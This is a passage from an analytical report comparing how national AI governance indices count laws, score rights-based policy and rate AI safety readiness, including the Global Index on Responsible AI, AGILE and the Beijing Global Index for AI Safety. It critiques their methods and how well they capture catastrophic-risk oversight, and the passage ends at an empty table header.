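The real lists of AI laws are as mixed as Country B's. Stanford HAI's examples of national AI laws include a Japanese act to promote AI research and use, and an American act against non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes. The 2025 edition of its AI Index included a French law on online piracy, because an amendment allowed the regulator to use AI to detect piracy. The 20 AI laws California passed in 2025 include its frontier statute. The state AI laws also include Montana's Right to Compute Act, which limits the restrictions a government may place on computing.

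A count of laws also can't show when their duties take effect or whether anyone enforces them. Colorado's broad AI law counted from its passage in 2024, even though the legislature voted in 2025 to postpone the main compliance dates to mid-2026.

Repeals are even harder to handle. In the 2025 edition, Stanford's team left out laws that a legislature had later repealed. That works for statutes, but not for the separate count of American federal regulations, which includes executive orders. That count barely changed, from 59 in 2024 to 58 in 2025, even though the Trump administration had revoked the Biden administration's main AI order, which included reporting requirements for advanced models. An order that removes rules can also add to the total. Stanford's list of AI regulations for 2025 includes the order that replaced Biden's, which gave instructions to remove barriers to innovation. It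 also includes an export rule on chips and model weights that the government issued in January and rescinded in May.

### Reading the rules instead of counting them

An alternative to counting documents is to read each one and score what it requires. In 2026 a single author did this for 21 AI governance instruments, scoring each against 29 subcategories of risk. Each of the 609 combinations received 0 if the instrument did not mention the risk, 1 if it only mentioned it, 2 if it contained some provisions to reduce it, and 3 if it backed those provisions with enforcement.

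The average score was 0.64 out of 3, and only about 2% of cells contained enforceable provisions. Almost all of those provisions came from two European Union laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Of the eight broad risk categories, alignment and control had the highest average, 1.04, which is barely more than a mention. Mechanisms for coordinating crisis response were among 11 subcategories with almost no coverage.

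This kind of scoring distinguishes Country A from Country B, which a count can't do. But one person chose the instruments and risks and gave all the scores, so someone else might have reached different results. The author published the scores with supporting excerpts, so others can check them.

The sample also mixes laws with voluntary frameworks, international declarations and company policies. Anthropic's safety policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the AI Act. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and no company policy received a 3 on any risk. The 2% figure depends partly on which documents were sampled, since voluntary documents contain no legal enforcement and including more of them would lower it.

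The average also gives low scores to narrow laws. A law that dealt perfectly with one risk and ignored the other 28 would score only 0.10, even though a law on biological weapons has no reason to cover job losses. A better way to judge a country would be to record, for each risk, the highest score of any binding law in force there. The 0.64 average describes a set of documents, some of which apply across borders, so it can't be turned into a ranking of countries. The more useful finding is that the documents rarely combine a specific duty with a means of enforcing it.

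### What a count can support

Counting still has advantages over close reading. Software can search the laws of 20 countries in many languages every year, while one person might take months to read 21 documents closely. Two people who apply the same search rule should also get nearly the same total, whereas they could easily disagree about whether a provision deserves a 1 or a 2. Counts can also show a trend before there is any evidence on enforcement.

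These are good reasons to keep counting, as long as the method stays the same or the counter recounts earlier years. American states passed fewer than 10 AI laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025, and a rise that large is very unlikely to come from search errors alone. It supports the claim that state legislatures have become much more active on AI, but not that they have become stricter, because the total includes laws like Montana's. A count measures activity, which can hold steady while policy reverses, as the federal figures for 2024 and 2025 show.

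A low count supports even fewer conclusions, because the country might have no rules, regulate through ministries, rely on a supranational law, or have all its rules in one statute.

For someone worried about catastrophe, the collections are probably more useful as sources of documents than as scores. The OECD's Navigator holds over a thousand policy documents, and Digital Policy Alert keeps the passages that led its software to classify each law. A researcher can search both collections for duties on frontier developers, then find out which authority enforces those duties and whether it has ever done so.

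## Rights-based scoring by researchers in each country

For the second edition of its Global Index on Responsible AI, published in July 2026, the Global Center on AI Governance hired a local researcher in each of 135 countries. IDRC, a Canadian public body that helps fund the index, describes responsible AI as AI whose design, development, deployment and governance respect and protect all human rights. The researchers also checked whether governments carry out their own rules, and knowing the country helps in finding out whether an authority has ever enforced an AI rule. Control of frontier AI would also depend on governments carrying out their rules.

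### How evidence becomes a score

The Center based its indicators on global commitments, including the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The indicators cover five dimensions: AI use in public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety. They also fall under three pillars: Civil Society Engagement, Enabling Conditions, and AI Policy, which covers laws and policies and their implementation.

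Each researcher filled in a questionnaire about one country, with evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. Together they produced more than 68,000 data points, or about 500 per country. The Center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) puts the total above 100,000, perhaps because it includes answers that reviewers later dropped. Reviewers checked the evidence, and the Center turned the answers into a score out of 100.

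The second edition distinguishes more sharply than the first between having a framework and implementing it. A framework can be a law, a policy, a strategy or a set of guidelines. Evidence of implementation can be an institution, a budget, a monitoring system or a public consultation.

Suppose an index covers ten topics and gives 10 points for a framework on each. A country that publishes one non-binding strategy, with a paragraph on every topic, scores 100. If the index instead gives 4 points for a framework, 2 more if it is binding and 4 for evidence of implementation, the same country scores 40. A country with a single well-enforced law on one topic scores 10 under either method. The second method gives much less credit for commitments on paper, but it still rewards breadth, as a count of laws does.

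The first edition, from 2024, had a different structure. It covered 138 countries and 19 topics, according to ICTworks, a website about technology in international development. On each topic, researchers looked for government frameworks, government actions and initiatives by non-state actors, for a total of 57 indicators. LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) explains that the builders then adjusted this evidence with outside measures, such as one of freedom of expression. The Netherlands came first in the Center's 2024 ranking and fifth in 2026, but the method changed so much that the drop may have nothing to do with Dutch policy.

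The Center calls its researchers local experts and received over 1,000 applications to join its research network. Its job advert, *Country Researcher* (2025), listed the post as entry-level and offered $1,000 to $3,000 a month. Someone early in their career can establish whether a law exists, whether it is binding and which office has a budget to enforce it, but judging whether a safety institute's tests would detect a dangerous model takes much rarer skills.

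Because each researcher covers only one country, it's also hard to tell whether a low score reflects a strict researcher or poor governance. Reviewers who look at many countries reduce this problem, and statisticians can partly correct for it when several people rate the same country.

### Many commitments, fewer enforceable duties

The average country scores about 35 out of 100. Norway leads with 74.66, followed by Italy with 72.71 and Ireland with 71.39. Countries in the Global North average 55, and those in the Global South average 27.

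A country can therefore rank well with a low score. Nigeria ranks 38th, ahead of 72% of the countries, with 45.93 points. Whitehead (2026) cautions in *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index* that leading Africa on this index is not the same as deploying AI. In the first edition, Georgia ranked in the top half with only 17.83 points, as the Georgian organisation IDFI reported in *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia's Results*.

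The Center's most useful results concern the gap between having a framework and implementing it. Researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases where a framework was active, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. Of 215 recent frameworks, 164 (76%) were non-binding.

Between the index's first and second editions, the average number of topics on which Global South countries had frameworks rose 88%, from 2.5 to 4.7. The Global North average rose only 35%, from 8.2 to 11.1, but the gap still widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4. Most of the frameworks behind the Global South's growth are nonbinding strategies and guidelines.

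| Topic | Countries with a framework |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | 58% |
| AI literacy | 53% |
| Reskilling workers | 53% |
| Children's rights | 41% |
| Gender equality | 41% |
| AI-facilitated misinformation and violence | 36% |
| Cultural and linguistic diversity | 35% |
| Labour protection | 29% |
| Environmental effects | 27% |
| Disclosure of the government's own algorithms | 18% |

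Governments seem more willing to promise training than to accept duties. On AI literacy, 71 countries have a framework and 106 show some activity, so at least 35 governments are acting without a framework. A count of laws or strategies would miss them, which is why it was worth recording frameworks and activity separately.

Evidence of implementation is still a fairly weak test, because a budget or a consultation counts and neither shows that any company or ministry has changed its behaviour. The method probably also favours work that leaves a public record. A safety institute may keep its agreements with developers and its most worrying test results confidential, so a researcher who relies on public documents could miss the work that matters most for catastrophic risk.

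### What the index means by safety

*Safety Accuracy and Reliability Thematic Area Narrative* (Adams and Stone, 2025), which the index's builders wrote as guidance for the first edition, describes AI safety as technical solutions that make systems work safely and reliably, without causing new harm or making existing risks worse. In this guidance, accuracy means that an algorithm's results are correct, and reliability is the probability that a system works properly over a given period and gives consistent, repeatable results.

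Researchers using this guidance had to look for legal frameworks that required accuracy or reliability, government action to promote safety, and similar efforts by non-state actors such as companies, universities and trade unions. Government action could mean drafting a law, forming a working group or setting up a body to check compliance. Adams and Stone's examples, all from Japan, are guidelines on the reliability of AI in industrial plants, work on international standards, and an AI ethics office at the technology company Fujitsu.

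The guidance doesn't mention frontier models, dangerous capabilities, testing before release or loss of control, but it doesn't rule them out. Adams and Stone write that AI should not pose disproportionate safety risks even under foreseeable misuse, and a public body that tested whether models could help with biological weapons would presumably count as government action. But a working group on the accuracy of factory software would count too. Safety was only one of 19 topics, so with equal weights it would have made up about 5% of a country's score.

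In the second edition, safety falls under the Trust and Safety dimension. None of the ten key findings that the Center announced in July 2026 concerns frontier models, dangerous capabilities, testing before release or loss of control. The closest finding is that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and neglect harms to people. The Center says that safety and security is one of the fastest-growing areas of AI governance, but that much of the activity concerns technical safeguards. Researchers found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries, and only 49 countries have frameworks on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence.

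The fast growth in technical safeguards doesn't show that governments already have catastrophic risk under control. If the builders still understand safety as they did in the first edition, a technical safeguard could be an accuracy standard for a chemical plant. The growth may also reflect a low starting point, because the Center's *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (2024) listed safety, security and reliability among the areas with major gaps. The Center's announcement gives no figure for technical safeguards to compare with the 36% of countries that have frameworks on misinformation and violence, a share that is itself higher than those for labour protection or the environment. The finding is good evidence that people have little protection from AI harms, but much weaker evidence that technical safety work is reducing that protection.

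The rankings also suggest that the index measures something other than frontier capacity. The Kyrgyz Republic comes second in Asia with 51.64 points, ahead of South Korea (47.69) and Singapore (45.21), which both take part in the international network of AI safety institutes. This order may be a fair judgement of rights policy, but it would be hard to defend as a guide to which government could test a frontier model.

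### Tiers and unranked assessments

*Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) rests on similar values but reports its results differently, sorting countries into tiers. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research group, rates each country on 12 metrics of alignment with democratic values. The project began in 2021 with 30 countries and soon grew to 50, with help from more than 100 policy experts in almost 40 countries.

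Tiers avoid some false precision. Italy and Ireland are 1.32 points apart on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which probably doesn't reflect a real difference in how well they govern AI. But a small difference near a boundary can still put similar countries in different tiers. With only 12 metrics, each one also counts for a lot, about 8% of the total if they have equal weight.

UNESCO's Readiness Assessment does not rank countries. Its questions cover a country's laws, society, science and education, among other subjects, and an early one is about the main obstacles to developing AI policy. The legal questions cover AI regulation, data protection, procurement, freedom of information, due process and the capacity of the public sector. Without a ranking, a government has less reason to hide weaknesses such as a lack of engineers. Outsiders can't easily compare countries this way, but a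 frank description of what is missing would be more useful than a score to someone planning how to improve oversight.

### The case for putting present harms first

The Center has good reasons to measure rights rather than catastrophic risk. AI systems already influence who gets welfare, housing, medical care and jobs, and how police treat people. Researchers found credible evidence of government misuse in about a quarter of the countries they studied, and the Center points to documented cases of unacceptable-risk AI in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. These harms are also easier to measure than catastrophic risk, because researchers can check whether a government has to disclose its algorithms but can't check the probability of an event that has never happened.

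Most countries also have no frontier developer to regulate. A minister in Benin can require other ministries to report which AI systems they use, but can't send inspectors to a laboratory in California. If an index scored Benin mainly on its control of frontier developers, the score would be close to zero every year, and the government would have few ways to improve it.

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) go further and object to how people talk about AI risk. They wrote in September, when warnings of catastrophe from the leaders of frontier labs dominated the public debate. In their view, risk depends on what people choose to name, measure and address, so it is not an objective property of a model. They argue that when officials treat risk as a technical problem, they put technical fixes before rights, accountability and remedies, and delay action on some harms.

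This is a fair warning to anyone designing an index, including a rights index, because the choice of indicators determines what gets named and measured. A catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims to interview and no court cases to cite, so researchers who look for documented harm will overlook it however likely it is. Even if most governments are right to prioritize present harms, those harms may not be a good guide to the worst harms that could occur.

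Some governments without frontier developers also see those companies as their concern. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* that, at the General Assembly in September, Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI. Many of these governments wanted more safety, a larger role in making the rules, and better access to AI.

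The Center's own work also overlaps with catastrophic risk. Its annual report describes a paper on AI safety in Africa that covers cybercrime and threats to critical sectors as well as bias, surveillance and disinformation. A plan for keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack would help against both petty criminals and attackers with a frontier model. An index based on human rights could also cover catastrophic risk, since an attack that killed thousands of people would violate their right to life.

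However, one of the index's original design principles fits badly with catastrophic risk. The research programme AI4D explains that the index's designers wanted to judge states by the progressive realisation of rights, a principle from human rights treaties that asks a state to keep improving as far as its resources allow. This is a fair way to judge a poor country's schools or its protection of workers. But a catastrophic-risk score would have to show what a state can do, because a dangerous model is no easier to contain in a country that has done its best with a small budget.

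### Whether rights institutions could also control frontier AI

Defenders of rights-based scoring can reply that the institutions that protect rights would also help regulate frontier AI. A body that enforces rights has lawyers, inspectors and experience of taking companies to court, so a state with one doesn't need to start from nothing when it begins to regulate frontier AI.

Italy provides some evidence that regulators can use privacy law to restrict leading AI products, even when the law wasn't designed for frontier models. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked the chatbot in Italy for about a month. The European Union's AI Act explicitly combines rights protection with frontier AI regulation by protecting fundamental rights and placing duties on the developers of the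 most capable models.

Italy ranks second on the Global Index on Responsible AI, and 11 of the top 15 countries are in the EU. But Italy's order against OpenAI only affected people in Italy, and did not stop the company from training models or offering them elsewhere. The European Commission, not national authorities, enforces the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. If Latvia's ninth place partly reflects the Act, it is a poor measure of what Latvian officials could do about a dangerous model.

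Disclosure duties would be harder to adapt. The duty that the Center found least often covers governments' own algorithms, and a public register of welfare software would contain no information about a company's unreleased model. Rights advocates usually want such information published, whereas a regulator might have good reason to withhold details of how a model helped someone design a pathogen. Redress also comes after the harm, which can still help a person whose benefits an algorithm wrongly cut off but is too late for an open-weight model that anyone can already download.

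A more recent intervention against frontier models used export control law. Domino and Weedon recount that a US directive led the American developer Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly after releasing them in June 2026. The index's evidence ended in September 2025, so its scores couldn't have reflected the episode. Even with later evidence, a researcher looking for rights frameworks would have little reason to record export powers.

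Still, an authority that can demand a developer's internal records, or shut down a system that millions of people use, could abuse that power for surveillance or censorship. The credible evidence of AI misuse in 35 countries makes this a realistic concern. Independent oversight and access to courts would make such powers safer to grant. Rights institutions are therefore probably useful for controlling frontier AI, but they would also need authority over developers, specialists who can test models, and access to those models before release.

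## Indices that score AI safety directly

In February 2025, a research group in Beijing published the Global Index for AI Safety, which attempts to score whether 40 countries have public bodies that deal with dangerous AI. The index includes a pillar on existential risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or something close to it, so it is the main counterexample to any claim that national indices ignore catastrophic risk. Much of its method comes from AGILE, the group's broader index.

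### AGILE and the match between governance and development

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries, up from 14 in the first edition. It sorts 43 indicators into 17 dimensions and four pillars: AI development, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. Its principle that governance should match development is a good starting point for anyone worried about frontier AI, because weak oversight is more dangerous when developers are more powerful.

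The total score doesn't apply the principle, though, because Zeng and colleagues average the four pillars equally. A country gains points for AI development whether or not its governance keeps up. Suppose one country scores 90 for development and 30 for instruments, another scores 30 and 90, and both score 50 on the other two pillars. Both get a total of 55, although only the first has the mismatch that the principle warns against. Zeng and colleagues identify such mismatches separately, by sorting countries into four types. They call Ireland, Israel and New Zealand "Governance Shortfallers" because AI there has developed faster than the policies for governing it.

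Only one of the 43 indicators measures risk. It counts AI incidents in each country, in total and relative to GDP, using the OECD's incident monitor and three similar databases. The builders subtract the result from 100, so more reported incidents mean a lower score. This indicator makes up half of the environment pillar, or an eighth of the total. Like the OECD's monitor, it misses dangers that never reach the news. Better oversight could also lower a country's score. If a government required developers to disclose accidents and then published the reports, the number of known incidents would rise.

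The effectiveness pillar's 17 indicators include public trust in AI, the share of women among AI researchers, and popular open models. None of them shows whether a regulator has enforced anything.

AGILE handles laws better than a simple count does. A country gets 100 points for a comprehensive AI law in force and 50 for a draft, and members of the European Union get credit for the AI Act. The United States lost points after the repeal of the Biden administration's AI order, which barely changed Stanford's count of federal regulations. However, the scoring rules still list the United States as an example of a country with full marks for comprehensive law, so the treatment isn't entirely consistent. A separate indicator gives 100 points for having any law on a particular field of AI. In the earlier example, the country with one strong frontier law and the country with ten narrow ones would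 probably tie on this indicator.

### What goes into the safety index

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) has six pillars and 12 dimensions.

| Pillar | Dimension | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Cybersecurity | Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency |
| Governance environment | AI safety incidents | OECD incident monitor |
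| National institutions | Safety institutes, networks, labs and consortiums | Survey of public information |
| Governance instruments | Laws and regulations | Survey of public information |
| Governance instruments | Technical and policy frameworks | Survey of public information |
| Research | Safety papers | DBLP, a database of computer science papers |
| Research | Safety patents | World Intellectual Property Organization |
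| International participation | Government | Ten declarations, commitments and meetings |
| International participation | Industry | The same ten |
| International participation | Academia and civil society | The same ten |
| Existential safety preemption | Government | The builders' assessment of national strategies |
| Existential safety preemption | Industry | Company grades from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit |

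The United States comes first with 76.0 out of 100, followed by the United Kingdom with 74.6, China with 72.7 and South Korea with 70.3. Twelve countries score above 40, and the other 28 countries score below 28.

The cybersecurity dimension helps judge how well a country could respond to an attack. The laws dimension is weaker. The index's builders acknowledge that most of the laws are about cybersecurity or online content. China gets credit for its 2016 Cybersecurity Law, the United States for a 2015 Senate bill, and the United Kingdom for its Online Safety Act. Several entries, such as Canada's C-26, are bills. The list omits the EU's AI Act, so France and the Netherlands are credited with no laws, even though the same group counted the Act in AGILE five months later.

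The frameworks are more relevant to catastrophic risk. Britain's entry is Inspect, its AI safety institute's software for testing models, and Japan's is a guide to evaluating AI safety. But neither gives officials the right to test a developer's unreleased model. No dimension in the index measures whether a government can demand information from a frontier developer or order it to stop.

### The existential safety pillar

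Government strategies for existential risk make up 60% of this pillar's score, and the builders marked them absent in all 40 countries. The other 40% comes from the grades the Future of Life Institute gave six AI companies in 2024 for their existential safety strategies. The builders assign four of the companies to the United States, one to the United Kingdom and one to China, which leaves 37 countries with no company data.

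The builders don't explain how they turned letter grades into scores, but the effect can be estimated. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses the American school scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a D+ 1.3, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0. The table below treats an A as 100, averages the scores of each country's companies, and gives the six pillars equal weight, as AGILE does with its four.

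| Country | Companies and grades | Average grade | Pillar score | Points towards total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic D+, OpenAI D-, xAI F, Meta F | 0.5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind D | 1.0 | 10 | 1.7 |
| China | Zhipu AI F | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other 37 countries | None | None | 0 | 0 |

Equal weights are an assumption, but they are consistent with the published US total of 76.0. With full marks on four pillars, 50 on the environment pillar (perfect cybersecurity and the worst incident record) and 5 on this pillar, the United States would score 75.8.

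On these figures the pillar runs from 0 to about 10 out of 100 and adds less than 2 points to any country's total. It does not affect the order of the 37 countries without a graded company. China and Peru both score zero on it, although China has a developer whose plan got a failing grade and Peru has no developer. The United Kingdom scores higher than the United States because the US average includes an F and the UK's score, which comes from DeepMind, does not. If the index's builders had assigned DeepMind to the United States, where its parent company is based, the United Kingdom would have lost the 1.7 points it gets from the pillar and finished barely ahead of China.

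Using newer grades would change the scores little. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, which would raise the American pillar score from 5 to 6.5. France would get its first company data, an F for Mistral, and its score would stay at zero.

Because the index uses an ordinary average, the United States scores 76 for AI safety readiness despite getting almost nothing on the one pillar about the worst outcome. A geometric average would give 38 of the 40 countries a total of 0, since a zero on any pillar makes the total zero.

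The government part of the pillar could matter more in future. Full marks for a national strategy would add 10 points to a country's total, enough to move Japan from fifth place to first. That would give governments a real incentive to plan for catastrophe, but it might also reward them just for publishing a document, because the index has no detailed criteria for a good strategy. The index marks every country as having no strategy, which hides some differences, such as Britain and the United States having done more than Peru. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the British and American institutes were already testing models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities in 2025, although that work isn't a national strategy for existential risk.

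Still, the finding that no government had a plan for existential risk, which the ranking alone does not show, is probably the most relevant to catastrophe in any of the national indices.

### Whether an institute exists

The index credits all of its top eight countries with a national AI safety institution. The only other country it credits with one is Argentina, which ranks 13th.

Argentina's entry is the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security. The Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 710/2024* (2024), which created the unit, gives it the mission of using AI to prevent, detect, investigate and prosecute crime. Its 11 functions include patrolling social media and the dark web, scanning live camera footage for wanted people with facial recognition, predicting crimes from historical data, flying surveillance drones and detecting cyberattacks. None involves testing AI models or otherwise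 making AI safe. The resolution states that the unit involves no budget spending.

Within a month, seven organisations, including Amnesty International Argentina and Access Now, had written to the security minister asking for information about the unit (CELS, *Solicitud de acceso a la información pública*, 2024). The safety index counts the unit in Argentina's favour, apparently because its name contains the words "artificial intelligence" and "security", although a human rights index might well count it against the country.

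France's entry is overstated in a different way. The index lists France as having an AI evaluation centre on the basis of a May 2024 agreement between two public bodies, Inria and LNE, to set up an AI evaluation programme.

China's entry is a network of existing institutions, which Singer and colleagues call the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its main job is to represent China in international discussions, and in mid-2025 it did not seem designed to test frontier models itself. Several members do run tests, including some on whether models could help users make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. The network's exact relationship to the Chinese government is also unclear. A fair assessor could give China some credit for the network, but less than for a government body with its own testers.

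These judgements have a large effect on the ranking. If the pillars have equal weight, an institution that earns full marks on its pillar is worth 16.7 points. The table shows what would happen if the builders changed their judgement of one country at a time.

| Country | Change | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Security unit no longer counts | 27.9 to 11.2 | 13th to 40th |
| China | Network no longer counts | 72.7 to 56.0 | 3rd to 7th |
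| United States | Institute no longer counts | 76.0 to 59.3 | 1st to 7th |
| Germany | Gains an institute | 49.4 to 66.1 | 9th to 6th |

The American row is plausible. In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still evaluates models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, under voluntary agreements with developers. It also has to assess foreign AI systems, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

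A researcher who scored the centre by its name might deduct all 16.7 points, even though it continues some of the most important tests. One who asked only whether a public body existed would deduct nothing and would miss a shift in priorities from safety towards innovation. Scoring the change properly would require comparing the institute's staff, its access to models and the tests it ran before and after June 2025, which may be hard to do from outside. A survey of public information can't, for example, score the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that the White House finalised in August 2026. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released it.

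The safety index doesn't appear to have a second edition, so its list of institutions still dates from February 2025 and doesn't reflect the American change.

### Signatures and safety papers

For international participation, the index counts how many of ten declarations, commitments and meetings each country took part in. These include the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, and the first meeting of the network of safety institutes. Two of the ten are declarations on military AI.

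Some of the ten involve no government. Individual scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, yet it is the only item credited to ten of the 40 countries, including Russia, Sweden and South Africa. Russia, for example, gets credit for participation because someone in Russia signed it. The index also seems to treat DeepMind inconsistently. It counts DeepMind as British when using the company's grade, but doesn't credit the United Kingdom with the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, presumably because Google signed them as an American company.

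A signature also lasts forever. A government that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and later closed its safety institute would keep the point.

There is still a reasonable case for counting participation. Singer and colleagues found that having senior Chinese experts at Bletchley and among the signatories of the extinction statement helped make AI safety a legitimate policy topic in China. Chinese experts with government connections then built a body that could talk to foreign institutes. Joining a meeting can therefore lead to new institutions, but these would appear in another pillar, so the index would count them twice.

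Papers are easier to count but less closely tied to what governments do. The builders found 9,521 safety papers from China and 9,319 from the United States, together more than half of the total for the 40 countries. They chose search terms using the International AI Safety Report and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. Their 13 categories include alignment and the control of AI agents, but also privacy, bias and cyber-physical security, so a paper on protecting medical records could count as much as one on detecting a model that deceives its testers. Neither paper would show that a government could test a model, and the same is true of the conference papers Stanford counts.

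Readers can also misunderstand these figures, as happened with Saudi Arabia's. The country came 11th in the index, and 8.3% of its AI papers were about safety, one of the highest shares in the group. Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* reported that the country contributed 8.3% of the world's AI safety research. Its actual share was 0.7%, or 217 of about 33,000 papers.

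*My global AI dataset from AI impacts to AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out a plan to build more safety scores from existing data in the Global Index on Responsible AI, UNESCO's observatory and OECD.AI. The combined dataset could save other researchers a lot of work, but it wouldn't include information that none of the sources collected, such as whether an institute has access to unreleased models.

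### The builders' place in Chinese AI governance

Yi Zeng, who leads both indices, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He has also served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. He has official roles in China, one of the countries his team scores, as a board member of a national committee on AI governance and of a national sub-committee on AI ethics. A Chinese national science programme and Beijing's science commission funded the work.

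Readers should know this, but it isn't evidence of bias. Public bodies fund other indices too, and the OECD relies on officials to report their own governments' policies. The *Global Index for AI Safety* ranks the United States and the United Kingdom above China, reports an F grade for a Chinese company, and lists the Chinese government as having no strategy for existential risk. Much of its data comes from organisations outside China.

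The builders had the most freedom in deciding what counts as an institution, a law or a framework. They were generous to China's network, but equally generous to France's planned centre and more so to Argentina's police unit. This looks more like a loose rule than favouritism, although a loose rule can still help the country whose institutions the builders know best.

The index may also be useful within China. Singer and colleagues describe a group of Chinese experts who have warned about catastrophic AI risks for years, while the leadership has prioritized economic growth. An index in which no government, including China's, has a plan could help these experts make their case.

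The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) presents AGILE alongside the OECD's observatory and the indices from Oxford Insights, Stanford and Tortoise. The *Global AI Governance Index* (2026), a newer Chinese index from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, scores 40 economies, giving equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. Countries score higher for supplying open-weight models and for helping poorer countries build digital infrastructure, but none of the four dimensions is devoted to safety.

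The Beijing group's safety index lists every institution, law and framework it counts, with links to the sources, so readers can check the group's judgements. The link for Argentina's unit, for example, leads to a government notice about new tools for fighting cybercrime.

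## How far the indices agree, and where China and the United States come out

The Beijing group's two 2025 indices ranked China first and third, while other publishers have ranked it anywhere from second to 32nd. In November 2025, Levy Yeyati of Torcuato Di Tella University measured this kind of disagreement by correlating the scores of seven indices.

### Seven indices compared

The correlation between two indices is 1 if their scores rise together in a straight line, 0 if the scores have no straight-line relationship, and negative if countries that score high on one tend to score low on the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one index that the other accounts for.

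Levy Yeyati began with five indices: those from Oxford Insights, the IMF, Stanford and Tortoise, plus Going Digital, an OECD measure of digital transformation in general. (The AI index that the OECD released in 2026 is separate.) He rescaled all the scores to 0–100 and correlated each pair of indices across the countries that both covered. The average correlation was 0.47, which means that one index accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other. When he added AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI, the average fell to 0.33, or about 11% of the variation.

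| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 |
| AGILE and IMF | 0.72 |
| AGILE and Oxford Insights | 0.50 |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 |
| Tortoise and Going Digital | 0.05 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford | −0.44 |

Two pairs of indices agree more closely than the averages indicate. Oxford Insights and the IMF both score how well a state and its economy could use AI, while Tortoise and Stanford both score research and industry. The United States and China may account for much of the 0.88 correlation between Tortoise and Stanford, because they score so far above every other country on both indices that they could produce a high correlation almost on their own.

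The correlation of −0.44 between Stanford's tool and the Global Index on Responsible AI looks doubtful. In the scores Levy Yeyati prints, the United States has more than twice as many points as any other country on Stanford's tool and ranks fifth of 138 on the Global Index. The United Kingdom ranks third on Stanford's tool and fourth on the Global Index. His appendix also shows positive correlations between parts of the two indices, such as 0.37 between Stanford's infrastructure score and the Global Index's national capacities score. For the overall correlation to be −0.44, the remaining countries' scores on the two indices would have to be very negatively correlated. If the figure is a mistake, the average correlation of 0.33 is probably too low.

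He also calculated the gap between each country's best and worst rank, which is 4 places for the United States, 31 for China and 61 for India. These gaps are hard to interpret because the indices rank different numbers of countries. China's worst rank was 32nd of 138, and China is in the top quarter of all seven indices. India ranked 4th on Stanford's tool and 65th on the IMF's index, but 65th is still in the top 40% there. Relative to the number of countries ranked, India did worst on AGILE, where it came 34th of 40.

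### Why the scores differ

Levy Yeyati gives five explanations:

- Builders define readiness differently, some as the ability to use AI and others as the ability to cope with its effects.
- They measure what is easy to measure, which favours countries with good statistics and documents in English. He thinks Uruguay and Brazil lose out because they publish much of their work in Spanish and Portuguese.
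- AI changes faster than the data, and each index draws on different years.
- Most builders apply one framework to every country, so a health tool that works on a poor connection in a rural clinic earns little credit.
- Each builder has a view of what good AI development looks like. Stanford's emphasis on research assumes that papers lead to benefits, for example, and Tortoise's assumes the same of venture capital.

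These are all reasons to distrust a score, but not all of them explain why the scores disagree. If every builder neglects documents in Spanish, every index will underrate Uruguay, which will make their scores agree more closely. Differences in definition, timing and values better explain the low correlations.

He adds that some of the disagreement may come from differences in country coverage, publication dates, data sources and scoring scales. The scales can't be responsible, because converting scores from 0–1 to 0–100 doesn't change this type of correlation. Coverage probably does matter, because the gap between rich and poor countries makes most indices agree more across 170 countries than across the 36 on Stanford's tool.

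A country's rank can depend on the year and the method as well as the choice of index. China rose from 23rd in the 2024 Oxford Insights index to 8th in 2025, the year Iida and colleagues changed the framework. That 15-place rise is about half the gap between China's highest and lowest ranks across all seven indices.

### China and the United States

The scores below use different scales, so they can be compared across a row but not down a column. China's overall Oxford Insights score is calculated from its pillar scores, using the weights that reproduce the published US total.

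| Index | United States | China | What it mainly counts |
|---|---|---|---|
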